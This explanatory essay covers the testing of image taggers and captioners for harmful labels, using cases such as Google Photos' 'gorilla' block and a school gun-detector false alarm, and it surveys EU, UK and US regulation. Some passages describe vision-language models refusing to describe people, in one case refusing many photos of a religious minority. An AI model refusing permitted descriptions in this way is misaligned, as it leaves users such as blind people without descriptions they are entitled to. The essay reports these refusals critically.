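The evidence from 2026 does not settle whether Ask Photos still has the primate block. Shah (2026), in *Google Photos users frustrated by new Gemini AI search feature*, reports complaints that it often fails at simple tasks such as finding a picture of a monkey at the zoo. A block would explain this, but so would poor search in general. Users also complained that Ask Photos could no longer find text in their images, and Google's *Use Ask Photos for photos, information & assistance* still warns of "unexpected or inaccurate results".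 Someone would have to repeat The New York Times' comparison, searching the same album for gorillas and kangaroos, to distinguish these explanations.

Google Photos seems to block other words too. In August, Android Authority's *Google Photos won't let you search for your weed pictures* (2026) described a user's complaint that searches for "weed", "cannabis", "marijuana" and "joints" returned nothing. The user said that the older search also failed, but that "hemp" brought up the expected pictures of cannabis. Android Authority suspects that Gemini's safety filters treat a search like a request to a chatbot, though it notes that this would not explain why the older search failed.

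The "hemp" result shows how blocking a word can fail. If a search compares phrases with images the way CLIP does, blocking one phrase doesn't change the similarity scores for the others, so a developer would have to block every phrase with roughly the same meaning, including misspellings and phrases in other languages.

Captioners are even harder to restrict than taggers. A developer can delete a label from a tagger, but a captioner writes its text one piece at a time and can express the same insult in many ways. Suppose a model is captioning a photo of a person and, for the next word, gives "gorilla" a probability of 60%, "ape" 20%, "person" 10% and "man" 10%. If the developer forbids "gorilla" and rescales the rest, "ape" rises to 50%, so half of the captions sampled from this point would still contain an insult. Blocking "ape" as well would leave only harmless words in this example, but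 a real model could write "two large animals" instead, and each of those words is necessary in other captions.

The developer can instead have another model read the finished caption and withhold it if it seems harmful. This catches rephrased insults, but it again depends on judging outputs, which misses some harmful captions and flags some harmless ones.

Vision-language models can also decline to answer. In its 2023 system card for GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, OpenAI reported that the model refused more than 98% of requests to identify a person in a picture. In ByteDance's benchmark, GPT-4.1 returned no caption in 12.9% of cases. These rates measure different things, and neither measures how often current models decline to mention someone's race, gender or disability. OpenAI also reported in the system card that blind testers of the app Be My Eyes wanted descriptions of faces,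 including their own.

A refusal usually counts as a pass in a test for harmful labels, because an empty caption contains no insult. Suppose one captioner describes all 10,000 photos in a test and produces ten insulting captions. Another refuses 2,000 of the photos, including most of those that show people in the dress of a religious minority, and produces five insulting captions. The second captioner has half as many harmful outputs, but it fails to describe many people from that minority. Testers should therefore report refusals separately and compare refusal rates between groups.

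### Kenwood High School's cancelled alert

For a label with serious consequences, a developer can require a person to check it before anyone acts. Baltimore County's public schools, in Maryland, do this with Omnilert, a system that looks for guns in images from more than 7,000 security cameras. East County Times' *BCPS Omnilert Mistakens Kenwood Student’s Bag of Chips for Gun* sets out the procedure:

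1. Omnilert detects an object that resembles a gun and sends an alert.
2. Trained staff in the district's safety department review it immediately and either validate or cancel it.
3. If they validate it, they notify the police. If they cancel it, nobody takes any further action.

Some review is essential with so many cameras. If the software checked one frame a second from each camera, it would process about 600 million images a day. Even a rate of one false alarm per billion images would produce about four false alarms a week.

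On 20 October 2025, 16-year-old Taki Allen was eating Doritos outside Kenwood High School after football practice. By his account, reported in Griffin (2025), he put the empty bag in his pocket, and minutes later police officers arrived, pointed guns at him and told him to get on the ground. They handcuffed and searched him and found only the bag.

The reviewers had already cancelled the alert. Particle News gives the times from district records:

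| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert flags a possible gun |
| By 7:06 | Safety staff cancel the alert |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert |
| About 7:23 | Police arrive |

The alert had reached the principal, Kate Smith, by a route that did not require the reviewers' approval. Eleven minutes later, she still did not know it had been cancelled, according to Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School*.

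Omnilert declined to release the image, so outsiders can't judge how much the bag looked like a gun. The company blamed the lighting, the colours on the bag and the way Allen was holding it. The reviewers took no more than about two minutes to conclude correctly that it wasn't a gun.

The district and the company said the system had operated as designed. That may be true of the detector and the reviewers, but the procedure as a whole sent armed police to a student the staff had already cleared. This alert would have counted as a success in a test that measured only how accurately people judge alerts.

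Suppose that reviewers wrongly validate a share *v* of false alarms, and that a share *m* of their cancellations don't arrive in time. The share of false alarms that lead to a police response is then

*v* + (1 − *v*) × *m*.

If *v* is 1% and *m* is 2%, police respond to about 3% of false alarms, and two-thirds of those responses result from lost messages. Relaying reviewers' decisions more reliably would help much more than improving the reviewers.

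Superintendent Myriam Rogers defended the use of the technology at a press conference that Thursday (Government Technology). Julian Jones, a county councilman, called for a review of the procedures and told The Baltimore Banner that serious accidents have "multiple failure points". The following week, he praised the schools and the police for their response, after both confirmed that they regularly review incidents (The Baltimore Banner). Another councilman, Izzy Patoka, suggested involving the Inspector General (ArcaMax). The district decided to retrain staff every year and clarified how principals and school police officers should handle after-hours alerts.

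Retraining staff may help, but it relies on people remembering the procedure during an emergency. A firmer solution would be to withhold each alert from principals until a reviewer has validated it. Based on the timing at Kenwood, though, this would delay a warning about a real gun by up to two minutes, which is presumably a reason to warn people at once.

On 7 November, another Omnilert alert brought police to Parkville High School in the same district. They moved students and searched the building "out of an abundance of caution", according to *AI alert system that mistook student’s Doritos for a gun*, and found no threat. Reviewers have a strong reason to report doubtful cases, since people could die if they miss a real gun. Human review therefore prevents fewer false alarms than the reviewers' eyesight would suggest.

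Human review would be impractical for most photo labels. If a service labels a billion images a day and a reviewer spends five seconds on each, it needs about 174,000 people working eight-hour days. A company could review only a few dangerous labels, such as "gun", but it would have to choose them in advance, and it would probably not choose a harmless-sounding label such as "jungle gym".

### What user reports can estimate

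Users see far more pictures than any test includes. Mitchell observed that, because billions of people use Google's services, even an error that affects one user in a billion will be discovered. Alciné exposed the "gorilla" label by complaining on Twitter. A report with the picture attached is good evidence of an error, and the developer can add the picture to later tests.

Reports are much worse at showing how common an error is. The expected number of reports is

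*R* = *H* × *s* × *r*

where *H* is the number of harmful labels, *s* is the share that someone notices and recognises as harmful, and *r* is the share of those that the person reports. The company knows only *R*. If it receives 12 reports in a month and one harmful label in ten leads to a report, there were about 120 harmful labels. If only one in 10,000 does, there were about 120,000.

A month without reports can be equally hard to interpret. By the reasoning behind the rule of three, it rules out, with 95% confidence, only values of *H* that would produce more than 3 reports on average. If one harmful label in 1,000 leads to a report, there could still have been 3,000 harmful labels. If one in 100,000 does, there could have been 300,000.

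Reports can rise even if the classifier has not become worse. News coverage of an insulting label may lead more people to look for similar ones or to complain about labels they would previously have ignored. Groups can also differ in how often they report. If members of one group have given up complaining, a company that compares report counts will think its classifier treats that group well.

Some harms are very hard for users to notice. Someone who searches for "wedding" and gets 30 photos may not notice that the app left out the one with unfamiliar religious clothing. A tendency to label men by profession and women by appearance is also hard to see in one person's album. For such harms, *s* is close to zero however willing people are to complain.

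Privacy makes the missing numbers harder to find. In *Ask Photos brings Gemini to Google Photos*, Google says that nobody will look at users' questions or personal data in the feature, except when needed in rare cases of abuse or harm. This sensibly protects family photos, but it means the company can't simply check the labels in a random sample of albums. It could ask for volunteers, but people who agree to share their albums may take different pictures from those who refuse.

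Volunteers' albums could still help a company estimate how many errors users fail to report. Suppose users have reported 40 distinct harmful pairs, and staff who check the volunteers' photos find 25, of which users had already reported 10, or 40%. If users have reported the same share of all harmful pairs, there are about 40 / 0.4 = 100 in total, and users and staff have both missed about 45 of them.

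This calculation assumes that users and staff find errors independently. But both would probably notice "gorilla", and both might overlook "jungle gym" on a photo of a memorial they don't recognise. The two lists would then overlap more than independent lists would, and the estimate of 100 would be too low.

### Incident databases

Public databases collect reports about many companies' products, so a developer can learn from a competitor's mistake. The AI Incident Database has one entry for the original "gorilla" labels and another for the later blocking of primate labels. The second entry, *Incident 587*, lists both minority groups and consumers who rely on accurate labels among those harmed.

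But the database's counts depend on what outsiders publish. The entry on missing primates has one report, the article in The New York Times, while an entry on biased predictive policing software has 17. These counts measure press attention, not how many people each system affected. The database also groups cases with the same causes, harms and system under the first reported incident, so one entry may cover a single error or thousands. A similar monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, collects incidents automatically from news sources, so it can't include errors that no journalist has covered.

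The database's dates can also mislead. It dates the missing primate labels to 22 May 2023, although Google had blocked "gorilla" in 2015 and Wired had described the block in 2018. Anyone who used the entry to study how quickly problems come to light would date the start of this one almost eight years too late.

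## What regulation can require when tests are incomplete

Developers can't find every harmful label before release, so no company could comply with a law that required it. Regulators can still set rules for how companies test, ban certain outputs, penalize companies for claims they can't support, and hold them responsible for errors that appear later. The EU's AI Act does some of this, but it imposes almost no requirements on the photo apps in which the best-known errors occurred.

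### Required tests in the EU AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that it covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU even if they are based elsewhere, so American firms can't avoid it by staying at home. The Act sorts systems by risk, and only those it calls high-risk have a direct duty to be accurate, according to Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2026), in *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?*

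Under the EU AI Act, an image classifier can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to or because of how it is used. A program that looks for melanoma in photos of skin would probably qualify as part of a medical device that needs an outside safety check. The high-risk uses listed in Annex III include recognising emotions, using biometric data to sort people by sensitive or protected traits, and watching students for cheating during exams.

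An ordinary photo tagger does none of these things. A diagram in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, marks the lowest risk level "not regulated", and a photo tagger would normally belong there. If Google released the 2015 version of its Photos app in Europe today, the Act would not require the company to test it for insulting labels. The testing duties probably would not apply to a gun detector for school cameras, like the one in Baltimore County, either, because the list's entry on education covers admissions, grading and cheating, but not security.

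Taggers inside very large online platforms are a partial exception. The EU's Digital Services Act requires these platforms, which don't include private photo libraries, to assess and reduce risks to fundamental rights. The 2026 amendments make those assessments the starting point for supervising any AI built into the platform.

Three articles of the Act set most of the testing duties for high-risk systems:

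- Article 9 requires the provider to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks and to test the system before release.
- Article 10 requires test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete for the system's purpose.
- Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life.

EU AI Regulation Decoded's *What Article 15 actually asks for* explains that Article 9 calls for testing against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds", which the provider derives from the system's purpose and the harm it could do. For example, a program that watches exams could foreseeably accuse a student of cheating when a disability makes them look away from the screen. The metric could be the false alarm rate for these students, meaning the share of honest students with that disability whom the program flags. The provider then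 chooses a limit for that share.

Setting the limit beforehand matters because a tester who has seen the results can always find a limit that the system meets. Suppose a provider sets out to show with 95% confidence that harmful outputs are rarer than one in 10,000. By the rule of three, it needs to test 30,000 images without a harmful output. If one output is harmful, the provider has to test more images. Without a limit set in advance, it could stop at 30,000 and claim that its limit had been one in 6,000.

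The Act doesn't specify the limit or even the metric. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues think this is unavoidable because high-risk systems are so varied, but they show how much the choice matters. Melanoma is so rare in the general population that a program that never detected it could be more than 99% accurate. Harmful labels raise the same problem. A photo service that labels a billion images a day, 99.9999% of them without a harmful label, still puts harmful labels on about 1,000 images a day.

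Article 10's requirement that test data be "representative" also makes rare harms harder to test for. A test set that matches ordinary use will contain very few unusual pictures, as the earlier arithmetic for religious dress at weddings showed. The provider may need extra images of rare kinds, but adding them would make the test set less representative. The provider can keep the extra images in a separate set and report the results for both.

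A test set that looks representative can still leave a group out. Suppose half of the people a system will classify are women and a tenth are Black. A test set of 1,000 people with 500 women and 100 Black people matches both shares, but all 100 Black people could be men. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues warn that testers who balance several traits at once often preserve the share of each trait but not of each combination, so discrimination against, say, Black women can go unnoticed. The Act requires providers to document accuracy for relevant groups, but someone has to decide which combinations of traits count as groups.

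Official standards were meant to settle some of these questions. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a technical standard formally recognised by the EU, is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and the European Parliament reports that only one standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The standard on accuracy and robustness is still in development, and Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues expect it to concentrate on procedure and leave the hard choices to providers. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) also find legal shortcomings in the Act's rules on robustness.

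### What the 2026 amendments changed

The EU postponed the high-risk duties partly because of the missing standards. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date for the uses listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. So in December 2026, no image classifier has to pass a test under Articles 9, 10 and 15.

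A company that has sold at least one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without ever meeting the duties, as long as it doesn't change the design significantly. Public authorities have a final deadline of 2 August 2030 for the systems they use. The exemption may discourage repairs. A company that finds an insulting label may block the word and leave the cause unfixed if it fears that retraining the classifier would count as a significant change.

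The amendments also make some tests easier to run. To compare error rates between religious groups, a tester needs to know people's religion, and EU privacy law restricts the use of such data. The new Article 4a lets providers of any AI system, including a photo tagger, use sensitive data to look for serious biases when this is strictly necessary. The same paragraph "does not create any obligation" to look for them.

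Two of the conditions make thorough testing harder. The provider may use sensitive data only if other data, including synthetic data, won't work. This favours generated pictures, which can hide errors that real photos reveal, as the minivan tests showed. The provider must also delete the data once it has corrected the bias, which makes it harder to repeat the test on the next version. The conditions aren't unreasonable, because they stop companies from indefinitely storing data about people's religion or health. But they mean an outside body with its own permanent test collection, built with people's consent, could be very useful.

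### Minimum standards for detecting illegal images in the UK

The UK has gone further towards a numerical pass mark, though for a narrower technology. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can order a platform to use accredited technology to find terrorism content or child sexual abuse material. The technology must first meet minimum standards, which the government published on 4 September 2026 as *Minimum standards of accuracy in the detection of terrorism and CSEA content* (2026). ("CSEA" stands for child sexual exploitation and abuse.)

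Ofcom's draft *Minimum Standards of Accuracy* (2026), from May, shows how the scoring works:

1. The developer answers a set of questions about each objective, such as performance or the quality of the test data.
2. An assessor gives each answer 5 points for robust and comprehensive evidence, 1 point for evidence with notable limitations, or no points.
3. The score for an objective is the share of the available points, out of 100.
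4. The technology needs at least 80 for its performance metrics and at least 40 for every other objective. It also needs at least 60 for each of four principles (technical performance, fairness, robustness and maintainability) and 60 overall.

The requirement for the overall score is redundant, because that score is a weighted average of the scores for the four principles and can't fall below 60 if none of them does.

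A score of 80 is a grade for the developer's evidence, not the share of illegal images that the technology finds. The draft sets no maximum for the share of harmless images that the technology flags (the false positive rate). This rate matters because a wrong flag accuses someone of a serious crime, perhaps over a photo of their own child on a beach. If a platform checks a billion harmless images a day, a rate of one in 100,000 means 10,000 false accusations a day before anyone reviews them.

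The lower pass mark for test data could allow large gaps in the evidence. If the data quality objective had five questions, a developer with excellent answers to two and no evidence for the other three would score 40. It would pass that objective, provided its other answers brought its technical performance score up to 60. A tool could therefore earn accreditation by performing well on a poor collection of test pictures.

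Ofcom's approach still has an advantage over requiring a single error rate. A developer could meet that rate by testing on easy pictures. An assessor who reads the evidence can ask which pictures are missing, though how well this works depends on the assessor.

### Banned outputs

A ban can remove a label without anyone finding a picture that triggers it, as Google's voluntary block on "gorilla" did. Two bans in Article 5 of the AI Act affect image classifiers, and both have applied since 2 February 2025. The first prohibits using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The second prohibits using biometric data, such as facial features, to sort individuals by race, political opinions, trade union membership, religion or other beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation.

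An inspector can check a tagger's compliance largely by reading its list of labels. If a company sells a tagger for monitoring office workers and its labels include "angry" and "bored", the inspector doesn't need to run a large image test. A captioner has no such list and might write "a frustrated employee at her desk" on one photo in 10,000, so the inspector has to sample and search its captions. One reproducible example would still be strong evidence of a breach.

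The bans are narrow. A photo app can still label someone "happy", because the emotion ban covers only work and education. A tagger that labels a woman in a habit "nun" is relying on her clothes, which probably aren't biometric data. The list of forbidden traits omits sex and age, although a system sold to infer them from faces may count as high-risk. The labels "gorilla" and "thief" don't name traits on the list either.

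Of the four types of representational harm, the bans mostly address reifying groups. They do very little about demeaning labels, and they could contribute to erasing groups. A company worried about the law may stop its captioner from mentioning religion at all, even when a blind user wants to know what a picture of a religious ceremony shows. The ban on sorting people still allows labelling of lawfully acquired biometric datasets, so testers can annotate faces by race and compare error rates.

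### Claims about accuracy and bias

The United States has no equivalent of the AI Act's testing duties, but a company that advertises its accuracy must be able to support the claim. In December 2024, the FTC, which enforces federal consumer protection law, took action against IntelliVision, which sells face recognition software for home security. Face recognition matches one face with another rather than labeling it, but the same principle applies to claims about labels.

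IntelliVision advertised its software as having one of the highest accuracy rates on the market and zero gender or racial bias. The FTC alleged that the company had no evidence for either claim. The company also said it had trained the software on millions of faces, but it had used images of about 100,000 people and variants of those images. The *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2024) notes that the software was not among the hundred best algorithms tested by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory. According to Biometric Update's *IntelliVision censured for misleading biometric accuracy and bias claims by FTC*, NIST's results contradicted the company's claims.

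Faegre Drinker's *FTC Sends a Reminder to Facial Recognition Tech Companies* (2025) reports that the final order followed in mid-January 2025. The order forbids the company to make claims about accuracy or lack of bias without "competent and reliable testing." In its guidance for other businesses, the FTC (2024) says a company needs proof when it makes a claim and that testing afterwards isn't enough.

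Because tests are incomplete, none can support a claim of "zero bias". If a program makes errors on about 1% of faces in each of two groups, a tester needs about 76,000 independent comparisons per group to measure the gap between them to within 0.1 percentage points, and a smaller gap could still remain. There are also many more than two groups to compare. A company can safely say how many pictures it tested, whom they showed and what it found. Microsoft's statement that its models "work well for all people" is much harder to support.

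A rule that requires companies to prove their claims about bias does not cover a company that makes no such claims. The FTC's case against the pharmacy chain Rite Aid instead concerned the company's use of face recognition to look for suspected shoplifters in hundreds of stores. The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had failed to take reasonable steps to prevent harm to customers. The settlement, reached in December 2023, banned the company from using the technology for surveillance for five years.

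The order also sets terms for any automated biometric security system that Rite Aid might use later. The company must assess the risks before using the system and at least once a year afterwards. It must consider how often the system is wrong in conditions like those in its stores, and whether errors are more likely for people of a particular race, sex, age or disability. It must stop using the system if it can't control the risks.

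These terms are a sensible response to some of the gaps in testing. A vendor's results on clear portraits are a poor guide to how the system will handle blurred pictures from a shop ceiling, so the order requires testing under the conditions of use. Repeating the tests every year catches changes in the system or the customers. The order allows for the tests missing some problems, and the duty to stop gives the company a reason to examine closely the ones they find. But the order binds only one company, and it came after the harm the FTC alleged.

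### Duties after release

Once a system is in use, people will try it on pictures that no tester chose. Article 72 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform in use, and Article 9 requires them to use those findings when they assess risks. Together, these requirements are probably the Act's best way of dealing with errors like "jungle gym". The European Union has dropped its plan for a compulsory monitoring template, and the Commission will publish guidance with a voluntary one by 2 September 2027, three months before the first high-risk duties begin.

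Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. An insulting label would count only if it broke one of those laws, for instance by discriminating unlawfully. A provider may also never learn of harmful labels that nobody complains about, so an empty incident register is weak evidence of safety unless the provider also checks a sample of outputs.

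The EU's new product liability directive instead makes manufacturers pay for damage. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. Someone harmed by a defective product doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damaged property and destroyed or corrupted personal data. It doesn't cover humiliation alone, so the friends in the "gorilla" photo would probably get nothing. A student whom police injured after a false gun alert at a European school might well have a claim.

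The manufacturer has a defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Courts have read similar wording in the previous directive quite strictly, which makes it harder to rely on the argument that nobody can test everything. In 1997, the EU's Court of Justice held that the defence depends on the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of what other companies in the industry usually do.

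The 2001 English case *A v National Blood Authority* is closer to the problem of harmful labels. Patients had caught hepatitis C from transfusions, some of them when doctors knew about the risk but had no test to identify the infected bags. The High Court rejected the producers' defence because they knew that some bags would be infected, even though they couldn't tell which ones. The ruling doesn't bind courts in the EU, but its reasoning fits image classifiers well. A company that sells a gun detector knows that such systems mistake harmless objects for guns, as Google's service did with a thermometer in 2020. Under this reasoning, the company couldn't escape liability by showing that nobody had thought to test the detector on a bag of crisps.

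An error of a new type is a harder case. The company could argue that nobody knew about it. The injured person could reply that anyone with the classifier and the right photo would have found it immediately, so existing knowledge was enough to reveal it. The second argument seems stronger to the extent that the defence depends on what science could discover rather than what one team imagined. Courts haven't yet applied the new directive to an image classifier, so this is a prediction. The defence also depends on what becomes discoverable while the manufacturer still controls the product, for example through updates, so a company that keeps updating its classifier will find it very hard to plead ignorance after the first public report of an error.

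### Certificate or excuse

People who accept that tests are incomplete can draw opposite lessons from this. One worry is that a company will cite a passed test as proof that its classifier is safe. The other is that a company will excuse its failure to catch a harm it should have caught by saying that no one can test everything.

The worry about certificates has some basis in the AI Act. Most providers of high-risk systems can assess their own compliance, and those that follow a harmonised standard are presumed to comply. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues fear that companies will settle for superficial tests designed to compare models, and will give little attention to the harm a model could do in use. Checklists can make this worse. *Article 15*, a compliance checklist from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes the item that robustness testing "covers all relevant scenarios".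 An honest tester could tick this only after listing the relevant scenarios, and the tick would then mean only that the test covered that list. The model could still fail under any condition left off it.

Ofcom tries to prevent this misunderstanding by stating in its draft that accreditation doesn't mean Ofcom has approved a technology or endorsed its use. The caveat is honest, but it works only if readers know about it, and a platform that buys an accredited tool will be tempted to mention the accreditation and leave out the caveat.

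The excuse that tests can't cover everything has done more damage so far, at least in photo apps. Flickr's tagger had called Black people "ape" a month before Google's did the same in June 2015, so the error was already public. Testing for it required ordinary photos of Black people and someone to look at the labels. A company that missed the same error in 2026 could hardly blame the trillion pairs it had no time to check. Tests can't cover every harmful pair, but that doesn't show that a company couldn't have tested a particular one.

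More compulsory testing would add to the burden on companies, and some lawyers think the EU already demands too much. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and that the amendments mostly provided more time without fixing this. A small company with a plant-identification app shouldn't need the test plan of a medical device. But a short test for known harms is inexpensive. At the speed assumed earlier, a tagger can process 30,000 photos of people in about 15 minutes, and a person could check all the outputs in about 42 hours.

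The EU's newest bans contain a standard that could help separate known harms from unforeseeable ones. Since 2 December 2026, Article 5 has forbidden AI systems that create intimate pictures of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If a system wasn't built for this, the ban applies only where such material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must reliably prevent the outcome and correct any observed or reported misuse.

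These bans concern image generators, but a rule for harmful labels could use the same foreseeability standard. "Gorilla" on a photo of a Black person would clearly be foreseeable, so a company without safeguards against it would break the rule. "Jungle gym" on a photo of a concentration camp was probably not foreseeable in 2015, so a company would have broken the rule only if it left the label in place after people complained. Each published incident would add to what other companies should foresee.

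A regulator could publish a list of known harms and require every large tagger to pass tests for them before release. Developers could tune their systems to the listed cases, as they can with word lists. Keeping some of the test images secret and replacing them regularly would reduce this problem. A pass would then mean only that the classifier didn't make these known mistakes on pictures its developer hadn't seen.

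### Saying what a test left out

Regulators can also address both worries by making companies state what they did not test. When everyone can see a gap, a company cannot easily use its test results as a certificate, and people can ask why it left the gap there.

Taken literally, though, the requirement is as impossible as complete testing. A company that has never thought of concentration camps won't list them among the things it didn't test. It can state what it did test in enough detail for other people to notice what is missing. Part of such a statement for a photo tagger might look like this:

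| Kind of image | Images tested | Harmful labels found | Highest rate left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weddings | 30,000 | 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Weddings with people in one minority's religious dress | 30 | 0 | About 1 in 10 |
| Memorials and former concentration camps | 0 | None | No limit |

The last row is the most informative, and a company choosing its own rows would probably leave it out, so someone else needs to write at least part of the list. A regulator could do this with help from incident databases and people from the groups that harmful labels tend to target. The company would then have to fill in every row, including the zeros. It should also report where the images came from, who or what judged the outputs, and how often the classifier returned no label.

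EU law already requires parts of this for high-risk systems. Recital 74 of the AI Act says that instructions for use should declare the expected performance and urges providers to avoid misleading statements. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want providers to document and disclose how they chose their test data, balanced it across groups and estimated the uncertainty. The 2026 amendments add that when one company turns another's AI system into a high-risk one, the original provider must tell the new provider about "known limitations and failure modes", unless the original provider has clearly ruled out such uses.

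If companies must disclose only known failures, one that barely tests will have fewer to report than one that tests thoroughly, and so will look better. Requiring companies to publish the number of images they tested for each kind removes this advantage, because the careless company's table would show many zeros.

Disclosure has other risks. Someone who wants to provoke insulting labels could use the table to find the untested kinds of photo, so a regulator might be given more detail than the public. A company might treat the table as a disclaimer and argue that it had warned everyone about the gap. The law should not accept this argument for known harms, since a zero beside "photos of Black people" would be an admission of negligence. Hardly anyone who uses a photo app will read the table, but journalists, researchers, rival companies and businesses that buy taggers would, and one of them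 might have a photo of a kind the company had not tested.
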